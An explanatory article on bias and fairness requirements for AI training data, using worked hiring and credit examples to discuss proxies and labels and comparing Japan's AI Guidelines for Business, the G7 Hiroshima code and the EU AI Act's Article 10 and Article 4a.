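# Bias and fairness requirements for training data in AI development guidelines

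## What are training data, bias and fairness?

Training data are the examples from which an artificial intelligence (AI) model learns, such as a bank's old loan files, a hospital's X-rays or a large part of the text on the web. Since 2017, governments and standards bodies have issued guidelines, and some legislatures have passed laws, to keep bias in these data from causing unfair treatment. The requirements apply to developers of language models and of systems that make or support decisions about people, such as whom to hire or who gets a loan. What the requirements mean in practice depends on the definitions of "bias" and "unfair", and both words have several meanings.

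### How a model learns from examples

When a model is trained for decisions about people, each training example usually consists of inputs, called features, and a label, which is the recorded answer the model learns to predict. For a credit model, the features might include income and existing debts, and the label would be "repaid" or "defaulted".

The model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called parameters, which are set during training. The *AI Guidelines for Business* (2026) of Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications and Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry give the simple example of y = θ₀ + θ₁x, which might become y = 3 + 7x after training. Large models have billions of parameters, but the procedure is similar. A program compares the model's predictions with the labels, changes the parameters slightly to reduce the error, and repeats. The developer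 then applies the trained model to new cases, assuming they will resemble those in the training data.

*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) describes labels as the "ground truth" that models learn to replicate. Labels are the only standard of correctness, so a model that reproduces a mistaken or unjust label still counts as accurate.

In a hypothetical hiring record, a firm received applications from 100 men and 100 women and hired 50 of the men and 30 of the women.

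| | Applied | Hired | Not hired | Share hired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 100 | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| Women | 100 | 30 | 70 | 30% |

Suppose a developer uses these 200 records to train a model that predicts the label "hired", with the applicant's sex as the only feature. The label is 1 for "hired" and 0 for "not hired", and training minimises the average squared difference between prediction and label. For women, a prediction of p gives an average squared error of 0.3(1 − p)² + 0.7p², which is smallest at p = 0.3. For men, the error is smallest at p = 0.5. The model therefore learns the two hiring rates in the table without anyone programming a prejudice into it, and any change that brought its predictions closer together would increase its error.

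The result is harsher if the model must answer yes or no. "Not hired" matches the records for 70 of the 100 women, so the most accurate rule rejects every woman, even though women's hiring rate is only 20 percentage points lower than men's. For men, either answer matches the records half the time.

Real models use many features at once, which makes such patterns harder to spot. The training procedure has no general way to separate a useful pattern (people with few debts tend to repay) from an objectionable one, because both are correlations in the records. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO, 2023), likewise concludes in its guidance for AI engineers that predictive models find and reproduce patterns, so they may well replicate any social inequality in the data.

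Language models learn from running text. During pretraining, the first and largest stage, they learn to predict the next word or word fragment, so nobody has to label the text by hand. In post-training, developers then adjust the model's behaviour, often using people's ratings of its answers. Language models also pick up regularities in the text, and the origin of these can be hard to establish. *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues, 2022), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), discusses systems that represent words as positions in a mathematical space, so that one can add and subtract them. Asked for "doctor" minus "father" plus "mother", such a system might return "nurse". The cause could be an old stereotype about professions, or the natural connection between the verb "to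 nurse" and mothers.

### Protected attributes, base rates and proxies

In the hiring table, sex is a protected attribute, which means that law or policy restricts treating people unequally because of it. Race, age, religion and disability are other common protected attributes, and the list varies from place to place.

A group's base rate is the share of its members who have the outcome in question. In the hiring table, the base rates are 50% for men and 30% for women. Such differences are normal in the data sets that researchers use to study fairness. In one of them, Adult, Ceccon and colleagues list 31% of men and 11% of women as earning more than $50,000. In a German credit data set, 73% of people over 25 count as good risks, against 58% of younger people. Base rates only describe outcomes, so the hiring table does not show why the rates for men and women differ.

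Deleting the column for sex usually does not remove the gap, because other features act as proxies, meaning that they reveal or stand in for the missing one. Suppose 80 of the men and 20 of the women list football as a hobby, and that football made no difference to anyone's chances. Half the men were hired whether or not they played, and so were 30% of the women. The 100 football players then include 40 men and 6 women who were hired, or 46%. The 100 others include 10 men and 24 women who were hired, or 34%. A model that can use only the hobby will therefore score football players higher. Its average score is 43.6% for men and 36.4% for women, so more than a third of the original gap remains.

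Actual proxies are often less obvious. Schwartz and colleagues mention that a model can infer race from postcodes and gender from browsing history. The ICO describes a credit model that picks up a correlation between creditworthiness and correct capitalisation in loan applications, and so may penalise people with dyslexia. Several weak proxies can also combine into a strong one, so Ceccon and colleagues measure proxies jointly by training a second model to guess the protected attribute from all the remaining features. The better it guesses, the stronger the proxies. In the football example, guessing "man" for every player and "woman" for everyone else would be right 80% of the time.

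A proxy may also be relevant to the decision. For example, an engineering degree can be a proxy for sex because it is more common among men in many countries, but it also matters for an engineering job.

### What "bias" means

In statistics, bias is a systematic error that pushes results in the same direction each time, whereas random errors tend to cancel out over many cases. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilos too high is biased, and so is a survey about internet use that people can only answer online. In everyday speech, the word means prejudice for or against some kind of person. The philosophers Danks and London (2017) complained that people use it sometimes as a neutral description and sometimes as a reproach, which confuses debates about what developers should do. In *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, they define it as "deviation from a standard". The standard may be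 statistical, such as the true value in the population, or it may be moral or legal.

This definition is useful because the same data can meet one standard and violate another. A complete and accurate archive of a prejudiced recruiter's decisions has no statistical bias as a record, but the decisions deviate from a moral norm. A model that overestimates every applicant's salary expectations by 5% is statistically biased but may not wrong anyone. However, *Conceptual Issues in Algorithmic Bias* (Stinson, 2022) argues that statistical bias can lead to morally significant bias, as when a diagnostic model fails the kinds of patients its training data mostly left out.

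Some bias is necessary for a system to do its job. A credit model, for example, has to disfavor people who never pay their debts. ISO/IEC's *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (2021), a technical report from two international standards bodies, separates desired bias, which a system needs to meet its objectives, from unwanted bias. The two Japanese ministries define unfair bias as bias that disadvantages particular individuals or groups and has no rational explanation. Anyone applying that definition has to decide what counts as a rational explanation.

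Unfairness does not require prejudice. US law, as Schwartz and colleagues summarise it, recognises both disparate treatment, in which someone fares worse because of a protected characteristic, and disparate impact, in which a rule that looks neutral disproportionately harms a protected group. A minimum height for a job could have a disparate impact on women even if the employer was not prejudiced against them. To test a model or data set for fairness, a developer needs a more exact standard, called a fairness criterion. There are several to choose from, such as equal hiring rates or equal error rates for each group.

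### NIST's three categories

Schwartz and colleagues sort the sources of bias in AI into three categories, which later guidance has borrowed.

Systemic bias comes from institutional procedures and practices that favour some social groups over others. It need not involve conscious prejudice, since most people may just be following existing rules. One example is a firm that finds its candidates through a mostly male alumni network.

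Statistical and computational bias arises when a sample does not represent the population, or when data processing or model design introduces a systematic error. For example, an archive of job applications would have this bias if it had lost the applications for part-time posts.

Human bias is systematic error in people's thinking, such as giving too much weight to a first impression. It affects the people who design and use an AI system and the people whose decisions the system learns from. Schwartz and colleagues stress that these biases are mostly implicit and that being aware of them does not bring them under control.

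NIST introduced this classification because it thought that efforts against AI bias focused on computational matters, such as how representative a data set is, and overlooked institutions and people. The classification makes "bias" a very broad term, and its categories overlap in practice. The ICO uses two categories, statistical and societal bias, and warns that they can be difficult to consider separately. Japan's 2026 guidelines also use "bias" as a general term for both the statistical and the psychological senses, including social bias, and cite NIST's three categories.

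### How bias enters the data

The best-known source of bias in training data is past discrimination. In an example that the ICO uses, recruiters have for years given low marks to applicants from certain backgrounds. A model trained with those marks as labels learns to give such applicants low marks too. More careful record-keeping would not help, because the records already show accurately what the recruiters did.

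Data can also contain too few examples of some group. Developers often use the data that is easiest to get, such as social media posts, which represent the users of one platform rather than the public. Some outcomes cannot be observed. For example, a lender never finds out whether the applicants it turned down would have repaid. When a model is trained on few examples of a group, it bases its predictions for that group on patterns from everyone else, which may not apply to it.

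The harm caused by under-representation is less certain than the attention it receives suggests. Ceccon and colleagues used five tabular data sets and two sets of medical images, and removed a growing share of the disadvantaged group from the training data, up to all of it. They also changed favourable labels in that group to unfavourable ones and varied the strength of the proxies, while leaving the test data untouched. Missing examples led to less discrimination than the literature usually claims, while biased labels combined with proxies could be far more harmful. The experiment treats the original labels as correct, which is questionable for data about arrests or income, but it compares these sources of bias under the same conditions. Similarly, the gap in the hiring table exists even though the table has equal numbers of women and men.

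Labels may measure the wrong thing. Developers often want to predict something they cannot observe directly, such as need, merit or risk, so they use recorded data as a substitute. Schwartz and colleagues describe the use of past medical costs to predict who will need care. Groups with poor access to health care, including African Americans, had lower past costs, so the predictions severely understated their needs. Similarly, the label "hired" records a recruiter's decision rather than how well the person would have done the job. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) points out that a system can satisfy group fairness criteria and still predict the wrong quantity, so comparing results between groups may not reveal the problem. Features can also measure the wrong thing. *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) gives the example of using "days worked in the past three years" to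 measure job stability, which counts against women who took maternity leave.

Where no record exists, developers ask people, called annotators, to supply the labels, for example by marking which online comments are insulting. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) treats annotation as a form of measurement in which each label reflects both the thing being labelled and the cognitive, contextual and social factors that shape the annotator's answer. If most annotators read a dialect as rude when its speakers do not, the model will learn to do the same. The same factors can affect the ratings that developers use in post-training.

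Finally, a system's own decisions can shape the data its successor learns from. The ICO describes an advertising system that shows computer engineering jobs to an audience of 90% men and 10% women because past data had that split. Few women then get the chance to click on the advertisements, so the next batch of data looks much like the last. In the hiring example, if the firm let the yes-or-no rule decide on its next 100 female applicants, the rule would reject them all, and the share of women hired in the combined records would fall from 30% to 15%.

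## What have AI development guidelines asked developers to do about biased data?

Governments first addressed bias in training data through soft law, meaning official guidance that carries no legal penalty. Japan proposed principles for AI research and development to the other G7 countries in April 2016. A body under its Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications published the *Draft AI R&D Guidelines for International Discussions* in July 2017 and draft principles for organisations that use AI a year later. An expert group of the European Commission published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* in April 2019. The OECD adopted a recommendation on AI the next month, and UNESCO adopted one in November 2021.

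All these texts oppose unfair discrimination, but they ask for different things.

| Text | Addressed to | Request concerning bias | Type of request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan's draft R&D guidelines (2017) | Developers | Take the measures needed to stop prejudice in learning data from causing unfair discrimination | Mitigation |
| Japan's draft utilisation principles (2018) | Service providers, business users, data providers | Pay attention to possible bias, including unrepresentative data and social bias in data | Attention |
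| EU expert group (2019) | Developers and others who work with AI | Remove identifiable and discriminatory bias when collecting data, where possible | Removal |
| OECD (2019) | Everyone with an active role in an AI system | Respect fairness, equality and non-discrimination | General value |
| UNESCO (2021) | Everyone with a role in an AI system | Make all reasonable efforts to minimise discriminatory or biased outcomes | Mitigation |

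### Removal, mitigation or attention

Japan's 2017 draft has nine principles, none of them specifically about fairness. It covers prejudice in data under its ethics principle, which mainly asks developers to respect human dignity and individual autonomy. According to the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *AIガイドライン比較表*, a 2019 table comparing Japanese and foreign AI guidelines, developers should take the necessary measures so that prejudice in training data, or a similar cause, does not lead to unfair discrimination. Because the aim is to prevent discrimination, a developer could leave a prejudiced recruiter's ratings in the data and correct the model or its decisions instead. The wording doesn't specify any measures or give a test for "unfair". According to the OECD's *AI R&D Guidelines*, an entry in a database of national AI policies, Japan prepared the draft as a basis for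 discussions in the G7 and the OECD, which may explain why it is so general.

The 2018 draft uses a weaker verb, 留意する, which means "to pay attention". It asks service providers, business users and data providers to pay attention to possible bias in an AI system's judgments, and to take care that nobody suffers unfair discrimination as a result. A firm could pay attention to a bias and still decide to leave it in place. However, the 2018 draft is more specific about what to look for, because it mentions both how representative the data are and the social bias within them.

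Only the EU expert group asks developers to remove bias. It limits this request to identifiable, discriminatory bias that can be removed during data collection. This is sensible for some problems. If an online survey misses older people, for example, the developer can interview some of them by telephone. The advice is less helpful for the hiring records described earlier, because more careful collection would not close their gap of 20 percentage points between men and women. The developer would also have to know during collection whether the gap was discriminatory.

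The OECD's fairness principle, as reproduced by the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, lists values such as dignity, privacy, equality and social justice, but does not mention training data. The OECD mentions representative data elsewhere in its recommendation, but in advice to governments on investing in open data sets. UNESCO asks developers to make an effort to address bias in a system's outcomes throughout its life, so developers can choose where to intervene.

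The *Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence*, from the civil society coalition The Public Voice, accept that all automated systems make decisions that reflect bias and discrimination, and require only that these decisions not be "normatively unfair". To apply this standard, developers need a moral or legal norm as well as a statistical check, but the phrase does not specify which norm.

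### The fairness rules in Japan's AI Guidelines for Business

In April 2024, Japan merged the 2017 draft and two later sets of guidance into its AI Guidelines for Business. The current version, 1.2, dates from 31 March 2026. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications and the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry address the guidelines to developers, who build models, providers, who put the models into products and services, and businesses that use them. The guidelines don't cover companies that only supply data. The ministries assume that whoever develops, provides or uses the AI is responsible for the data, so a developer that buys a data set is also responsible for its biases.

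Fairness is now one of the guidelines' ten common principles. Under the guidelines, businesses should try to eliminate unfair and harmful bias and discrimination based on race, gender, national origin, age, political opinion, religion and similar grounds. Before developing, providing or using a system, they should also recognise that some bias is unavoidable and decide whether it is allowable "from the viewpoints of respect for human rights and diverse cultures".

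This duty to judge the remaining bias goes further than the earlier texts because it requires a decision. But the ministries set no limit on acceptable bias and no procedure for deciding, and they leave the decision to a business that usually has an interest in going ahead. If a developer has reduced the gap between men and women in the hiring example from 20 percentage points to 5, it must decide whether 5 points is acceptable, and the principle gives no basis for setting the limit at 5 rather than 10 or 1. Respect for human rights and respect for diverse cultures may also conflict, for example where local custom keeps women out of certain jobs.

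The ministries apply the fairness principle to developers in two items, D-3 i and D-3 ii. The D stands for "developer" and the 3 is the principle's number.

Under item D-3 i, on data preparation, developers should take reasonable measures to control data quality, bearing in mind that bias can also arise from the way a model learns, including biases not visible in the training data. The ministries state that nobody can completely eliminate bias from training data or the training process, and conclude that developers should train models on representative data and check the resulting systems for unfair bias, meaning bias without a rational explanation.

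In the hiring example, if half of the firm's future applicants will be women, a data set with 100 men and 100 women is representative in that respect and meets the requirement. A model trained on it still reproduces the 20-point gap. The developer finds the gap only by checking the system, and must then decide whether there is a rational explanation for it. The gap might exist because men had more of the experience that the job needs, or because the recruiters preferred men.

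Item D-3 ii, on model development, repeats the requirements for representative data and a check. It adds that other technical elements can introduce bias, such as user prompts, the reference material a model uses when it answers, and connected outside services. For example, a language model could give slanted answers about job applicants because of the company documents it looks up, even if its training data were unbiased.

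The ministries accept that some bias will remain, so a developer can have biased data and still comply with the guidelines, depending on what it did about the bias. Several other items cover records of that work. Developers should document how they collected and labelled their data, as far as possible in a form that lets third parties verify it, although they do not have to disclose all of these documents. They should also tell providers what measures they took against bias. In the Japanese appendix to version 1.2, the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications says that providers should regularly evaluate a model's inputs, outputs and grounds for judgment, and prompt the developer to reassess the model if necessary.

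The two ministries also acknowledge that fairness can conflict with other aims, and warn that too much focus on accuracy may compromise privacy or fairness. When aims conflict, they ask developers to decide based on business risks and social impacts. The guidelines do not rank fairness above accuracy, so a developer who gives up some fairness for accuracy may still be following them.

### Practical methods in the appendix

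The main text of the *AI Guidelines for Business* covers why businesses should act and what they should aim for. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *AI Guidelines for Business Appendix* (2025), which accompanied version 1.1, gives examples of methods they can use, but they need not adopt all of them.

Before training, developers should decide which features to leave out. Models should generally not learn attributes that may cause prejudice or discrimination, such as race, ethnicity or gender. To help them choose, the ministry refers developers to international human rights rules and to Article 14 of Japan's constitution, which forbids discrimination based on race, creed, sex, social status or family origin. An exception covers limited cases such as checking a system for unfair bias. Without a record of applicants' sex, for example, a developer cannot compare the results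 for men and women.

Leaving out a feature does not remove its proxies, as the earlier example of football and sex showed. The two ministries warn in the 2026 main text that a model may infer race or gender from related information after developers have removed those attributes. They give the same warning about intersectional bias, which arises from a combination of attributes. For example, a model might treat women and older people fairly on average but older women badly.

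The appendix also suggests changing the data. Developers can delete some examples and adjust annotations so that the gender ratio suits the system's purpose. They can review the labels, since the people who assign them may be biased, intentionally or not. They can also use inverse probability weighting, which gives more weight to examples from groups that are scarce in the data. In a data set of 160 men and 40 women, for example, the proportions are 0.8 and 0.2. Each man's record would get a weight of 1/0.8 = 1.25 and each woman's a weight of 1/0.2 = 5, four times as much.

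A better gender ratio or this kind of weighting would not change the result in the hiring example, because the gap is in the labels. A developer could close the gap by changing 20 of the women's labels from "not hired" to "hired", but would have to decide which women should have got the job, or choose them at random. The appendix mentions reviewing labels but does not explain how to recognise a wrong one.

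During training, developers can add a penalty for unfairness to the error that the training procedure minimises. In the hiring example, the model's scores were 0.5 for men and 0.3 for women. Suppose the developer adds a penalty of λg², where g is the gap between the two scores and λ is a number that the developer chooses. The average score stays at 0.4. Narrowing the gap from 0.2 to g adds (0.2 − g)²/4 to the average squared error, and the sum of this extra error and the penalty is smallest when

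g = 0.2 / (1 + 4λ).

With λ = 0 the gap remains 20 percentage points. It falls to 10 points with λ = 0.25 and to 4 points with λ = 1, but never reaches zero. The developer has to choose the size of λ, which sets how much accuracy to give up. The developer also has to choose what to penalise, since a difference in error rates could equally be used. The appendix lists several fairness criteria and leaves the choice to each business.

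For models such as chatbots, the ministry suggests reinforcement learning from human feedback, which steers a model towards answers people rate highly. This can reduce offensive output but, like other annotation, can also pass on the raters' prejudices.

After training, developers should monitor the data and the results, and rebuild the data set if necessary. The appendix recommends human judgment in three situations: when statistical predictions are very uncertain, when a decision affects people so much that they need a convincing reason for it, and when training data contain social bias against minorities. Using past hiring decisions as training data could easily involve all three. People tend to defer to automated recommendations, which limits how much a human reviewer can help, so the ministries also ask businesses to take measures against this tendency.

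The appendix illustrates its advice with "Loan in 7 minutes", a fully automated credit decision system. Its designers consulted stakeholders and assigned numerical weights to business criteria, such as income and transaction history, and to attributes relevant to fairness, such as age, gender and nationality. They also used software to check for bias against combinations of these attributes. Consulting stakeholders is a reasonable way to choose the weights, since the data cannot determine them. However, the example gives no figures for the gaps between groups before or after these steps, so it does not show that the method made lending fairer. Full automation also fits poorly with the ministries' advice to consider human intervention.

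### Changes in versions 1.1 and 1.2

The ministries call the guidelines a "living document" and have revised them three times since April 2024. Version 1.1, from spring 2025, included changes to the appendix on environmental risks and on contracts between companies in the AI supply chain, according to the law firm Anderson Mori & Tomotsune (2025).

Version 1.2 changed the English wording of the rules on bias. The earlier D-3 i stated that bias could not be completely eliminated "from the process of training data", while the new wording covers both the data and the training process. The earlier D-3 ii had developers make sure that systems "assume no bias", although the same sentence stated that bias cannot be completely eliminated. The new version asks them to check for the absence of *unfair* bias, a goal they could in principle reach. The English texts are provisional translations, so some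 of these differences may come from the translation.

The two ministries also added a reference to Japan's 2025 law on promoting AI. They extended the G7's guiding principles for AI to all businesses that work with AI; the corresponding section had previously covered only businesses involved in the most advanced systems. But they relaxed the wording on a more detailed G7 code for developers of those systems. Under version 1.1, these developers "should comply" with the code. In the marked-up Japanese appendix to version 1.2, the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications replaced this with a phrase meaning that it is desirable to refer to the code.

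### The Hiroshima code of conduct and its reports

The G7 code of conduct came out of the Hiroshima AI Process, which the member countries started in 2023 under Japan's presidency to discuss rules for generative AI. G7 leaders endorsed the code that October. It is voluntary and applies to organisations that develop the most advanced AI systems, including the large models behind chatbots.

The last of the eleven clauses covers data. It encourages organisations to manage the quality of their data, including training data and data collection, "to mitigate against harmful biases". "Encourage" is weaker than the "should" used in many other clauses. The clause's example measures are transparency, training techniques that preserve privacy, and testing and fine-tuning to stop systems from revealing confidential or sensitive data. Apart from transparency, these measures protect privacy and do little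 about bias. The Japanese appendix has more advice on skewed text and prejudiced labels.

Elsewhere, the code treats harmful bias as a risk of the finished system. Developers commit to consider it, as appropriate, when they test their models, and they should discuss it in their public transparency reports. For language models, testing may be more practical than inspecting the data, since nobody can read an entire pretraining dataset, but a test finds only the kinds of bias it covers.

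Since February 2025, the OECD has run a reporting framework in which developers describe how they follow the code. By March 2026, 25 organisations had published reports, nine of them Japanese companies. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications lists seven groups of questions:

- identifying and evaluating risks
- managing risks and information security
- transparency reporting
- governance and incident management
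- authenticating content and tracing its origin
- research and investment in safety
- advancing human and global interests

None of the seven groups of questions is devoted to training data, but a question in the risk management group asks how an organisation promotes data quality and mitigates harmful bias, including in training and data collection. The companies write the answers themselves. Outsiders can use the answers to see which policies a company claims to have and to hold it to them, but the code contains no common measure of bias for comparing two companies' data.

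According to the two ministries' summary in the 2026 guidelines, participants reported that the exercise improved team coordination, let companies compare their governance with international standards, made internal communication clearer, and made the allocation of resources more visible. These effects are useful to organisations, but none of them is a change in a data set or in how a model treats people.

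### Flexibility and enforcement

The two ministries prefer guidance to binding rules because AI changes faster than legislators can write and enforce laws, and because detailed obligations might inhibit innovation. They also argue that businesses should match their precautions to the risk, since excessive measures could reduce the benefits of AI. These arguments have some force for biased data. Data that are representative for a hospital in Osaka may be useless for a lender in Hokkaido, and a method that suits a table of loan records may not work on a trillion words of text, so a law that required a single method would suit many systems badly.

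The main objection is that the guidance is voluntary. The ministries rely on firms' self-interest and warn that a business may lose opportunities if society considers its efforts inappropriate or insufficient. But society can react only to what it can see, and a rejected job applicant sees the outcome of one application, not the hiring rates for men and women. The guidelines do not require the developer to publish those rates. The accompanying checklist and worksheet are for self-assessment. According to the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications and Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry's *Outline of “AI Guidelines for Business Appendix Ver1.2”* (2026), each business can adapt them to its own circumstances and need not use every item in the worksheet.

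Japan's 2025 law does not fill this gap. It mainly sets out basic policies, and many of its provisions are directed at national and local governments, according to Chambers' *AI Regulation in Japan*. Existing laws on privacy and other matters still apply to AI, and the guidelines remind businesses to obey them. The law firm Oh-Ebashi (2026) reports that the ministries are also considering a handbook and a chatbot to help businesses use the guidelines. These would not affect firms that see no reason to comply, but they would help firms that want to comply and do not know how, which may well be the larger problem among small companies.

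There is little evidence on whether the guidance has reduced bias. The OECD database entry on the 2017 draft, last updated in May 2023, records that nobody had evaluated it. In the 2025 appendix, companies describe their own efforts. NTT DATA, a large Japanese IT company, reports that its internal rules require a risk check for AI development projects, and that it dealt with risks in about 200 projects between April 2023 and the end of 2024. This shows that a company can take AI risks seriously without a legal duty. However, NTT DATA began this work in 2019, five years before the guidelines appeared, and it does not say how many of the projects involved biased data or what happened to the bias.

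Guidance can also become binding when another authority adopts it. The city of Kobe drew on the national guidelines and the EU's AI Act to write an ordinance on its own use of AI, which the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications presents as an example in the appendix. The ordinance also covers contractors that carry out the city's work. Before the city uses AI for administrative actions, its staff must assess the risks under ten headings, one of which is fairness and measures against bias, but they still have to decide for themselves which biases are unfair. If a use could significantly affect citizens' rights, the city's information security department reviews it with a 48-item worksheet. Otherwise, the head of the department concerned goes through a checklist.

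## What does European Union law require of training data?

Unlike the voluntary guidance described so far, the European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, legally requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as systems for hiring or credit scoring, to address bias in their data. A provider is a company or public body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into use under its own name. The organisation that uses the system is the deployer. A provider that breaks the rules for high-risk systems can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

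Article 10 of the AI Act sets the main duty for training data but does not apply yet. In July 2026 the EU postponed it and added Article 4a, which lets developers use sensitive personal data to look for bias. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, combines the old and new wording.

### Article 10, clause by clause

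Article 10 covers training, validation and testing data. Developers use validation data to tune the learning process and testing data for an independent check before the system goes on the market. For high-risk systems that do not learn from data, such as those that follow hand-written rules, the article covers only testing data.

| Clause | Duty of the provider | In the hiring example |
|---|---|---|
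| 10(2)(a)–(c) | Manage design choices, data collection and preparation, including labelling | Know where the 200 applications came from and why the firm collected them |
| 10(2)(d) | Formulate assumptions about what the data measure and represent | Decide whether "hired" stands for ability or for a recruiter's approval |
| 10(2)(e) | Assess whether the data are available, sufficient in quantity and suitable | Ask whether 200 records are enough |
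| 10(2)(f) | Examine the data for certain kinds of bias | Compare the hiring rates of 50% and 30% and ask why they differ |
| 10(2)(g) | Take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate those biases | Correct the labels, for instance |
| 10(2)(h) | Identify gaps that prevent compliance and ways to address them | Notice that the applications for part-time posts are missing |
| 10(3) | Use relevant and sufficiently representative data, as complete and free of errors as possible | Check that past applicants resemble future ones |
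| 10(4) | Take account of the place and setting in which the system will work | Check whether records from another country are usable |

Clause (d) addresses labels that measure the wrong thing. If the developers who used medical costs to predict the need for care had written down their assumption that costs reflect need, a colleague could have asked whether it held for people with poor access to doctors.

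Clause (g) requires the provider only to mitigate bias, while the EU's expert group asked in 2019 for its removal. The mitigation measures are part of managing the data sets, so they presumably include changes to the data, but the clause does not list any.

Paragraph 3 requires data to be relevant and "sufficiently representative", but complete and free of errors only "to the best extent possible". These requirements depend on the system's intended purpose. The data must also have appropriate statistical properties, including for the groups of people on whom the provider intends the system to be used. A provider may combine several data sets to meet these requirements.

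Representative data can still include too few people from a minority to reveal a bias. Suppose 2% of a firm's applicants belong to an ethnic minority, and the firm has 1,000 records that match this share exactly, so only 20 are for minority applicants. If these applicants have a 40% chance of being hired, the standard error of their observed hiring rate is √(0.4 × 0.6 / 20), or about 11 percentage points, and the firm could easily miss a real gap of 10 points. With 80 minority records, the error would fall to about 5.5 points, but the minority would then be over-represented. The AI Act's phrase "sufficiently representative" is loose enough to allow the firm either to match the minority's share or to over-represent it.

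A record of a prejudiced recruiter's decisions could be complete and free of errors under paragraph 3, but clauses (f) and (g) would still require the provider to address the prejudice.

### Which biases count

Clause (f) is narrower than the voluntary guidelines because it covers only biases that are likely to affect people's health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law already prohibits. Providers must take particular care when a system's outputs influence its later inputs, as with the job advertisements that mostly men saw.

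In employment, EU law prohibits discrimination based on sex, racial or ethnic origin, religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation. It covers both direct and indirect discrimination, which roughly correspond to disparate treatment and disparate impact in US law. A model that scores women lower because they are women would discriminate directly. A neutral rule that disadvantages a group is indirect discrimination unless it has a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it. A model that favours football players would probably discriminate indirectly against women, since most players are men and football has no bearing on most jobs. An employer could justify asking for an engineering degree for an engineering job, even if fewer women have one.

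Article 10 names no fairness metric and sets no threshold, so no particular gap between groups, such as men and women, is automatically a breach or automatically safe. Article 9, on risk management, requires providers to choose metrics and probabilistic thresholds that suit the system's intended purpose before testing the system against them. Providers must also reduce the remaining risk to a level "judged to be acceptable". Under Article 13, the instructions for use must report, when appropriate, how well the system performs for particular groups.

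### Why a search for bias may need sensitive data

A lender that wants to know whether its model treats an ethnic minority worse has to know which applicants belong to that minority. Ethnicity is one of the special categories of personal data, which the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in principle forbids organisations to process. The others include religion, political opinions, trade union membership, health and sexual orientation. Leaving ethnicity out of the data does not ensure equal treatment, because proxies for it remain.

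Sex and age are not special categories, so the developer in the hiring example could compare men and women under the ordinary rules for personal data. The developer would need a special legal basis to compare applicants by ethnicity or disability.

The former Article 10(5) gave that legal basis only to providers of high-risk systems. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced it with Article 4a. The first part of the new article still allows these providers to process special categories of data exceptionally, as far as this is "strictly necessary" to find and correct bias under clauses (f) and (g). The second part extends the permission to deployers of high-risk systems and to providers and deployers of all other AI systems and models, including language models. They may use it only for the kinds of bias that Article 10 covers, and the regulation states that they have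 no obligation to carry out such checks.

Everyone who relies on Article 4a must meet six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic (artificially generated) or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively.
- Technical measures limit re-use of the data and protect them with state-of-the-art security, including pseudonymisation, which replaces names with codes.
- Only authorised people bound by confidentiality have access, under strict and documented controls.
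- No other party receives the data or gains access to them.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why it had to use these data and why other data were not enough.

The first condition applies differently to detecting bias and correcting it. An anonymous table of loan approvals by ethnic group may be enough to reveal a gap, but the lender may need to know the ethnicity of individual applicants to retrain the model. The fourth and fifth conditions protect privacy but could make checks harder. Read literally, the ban on access by other parties would stop a provider from giving the records to an outside auditor. And a provider that has deleted the data after correcting a bias must collect new data to check whether the bias has returned.

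### The data protection authorities' objections

These six conditions are almost identical to those in the former Article 10(5). The European Commission's proposal of November 2025 would have loosened the rules more than the final text does. According to a Council of the EU document, the proposal was meant to make it easier for providers and deployers of all AI systems and models to comply with data protection law.

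The *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026) supported the extension in principle. It was a joint response from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions. They reasoned that using sensitive data creates risks for the people concerned, but that undetected bias may harm more people once a system is in use, and that no list of high-risk systems can include every system that poses substantial risks. Their objections concerned the limits of the permission.

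| Request by the EDPB and EDPS | Text that the EU adopted |
|---|---|
| Require strict necessity throughout. The proposal had "necessary" for high-risk providers and "necessary and proportionate" for the others | "Strictly necessary" for everyone |
| Outside high-risk systems, allow the processing only if the possible harm from bias is sufficiently serious | No separate test of seriousness |
| Limit the wider permission to the biases in Article 10(2)(f) | Adopted |
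| Give examples of systems outside the high-risk category that would justify the processing | One example: tools that assess applications for public permits or licences |
| Clarify whether the wording "may" was meant to create a duty to look for bias | A sentence rules out any such duty |

The authorities therefore got most of what they wanted. The missing test of seriousness matters less because a bias must still be likely to affect health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. But a company that suspects a slight bias in a minor product could argue that it meets this condition, and use its customers' health data to check. The EDPB and EDPS also pointed out that the GDPR still applies in full and that data protection authorities would be the main supervisors of this processing.

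### When the rules apply

The European Union postponed the duties for high-risk systems because the technical standards were late and many countries had not yet set up supervisory authorities.

| Rule | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Article 10 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 10 for AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
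| Permission to process special categories of data | 2 August 2026, as Article 10(5) | 27 July 2026, as Article 4a |

Article 4a is among the Act's general provisions, so the postponement does not affect it. The EU intended this so that providers could look for bias while they prepare for Article 10.

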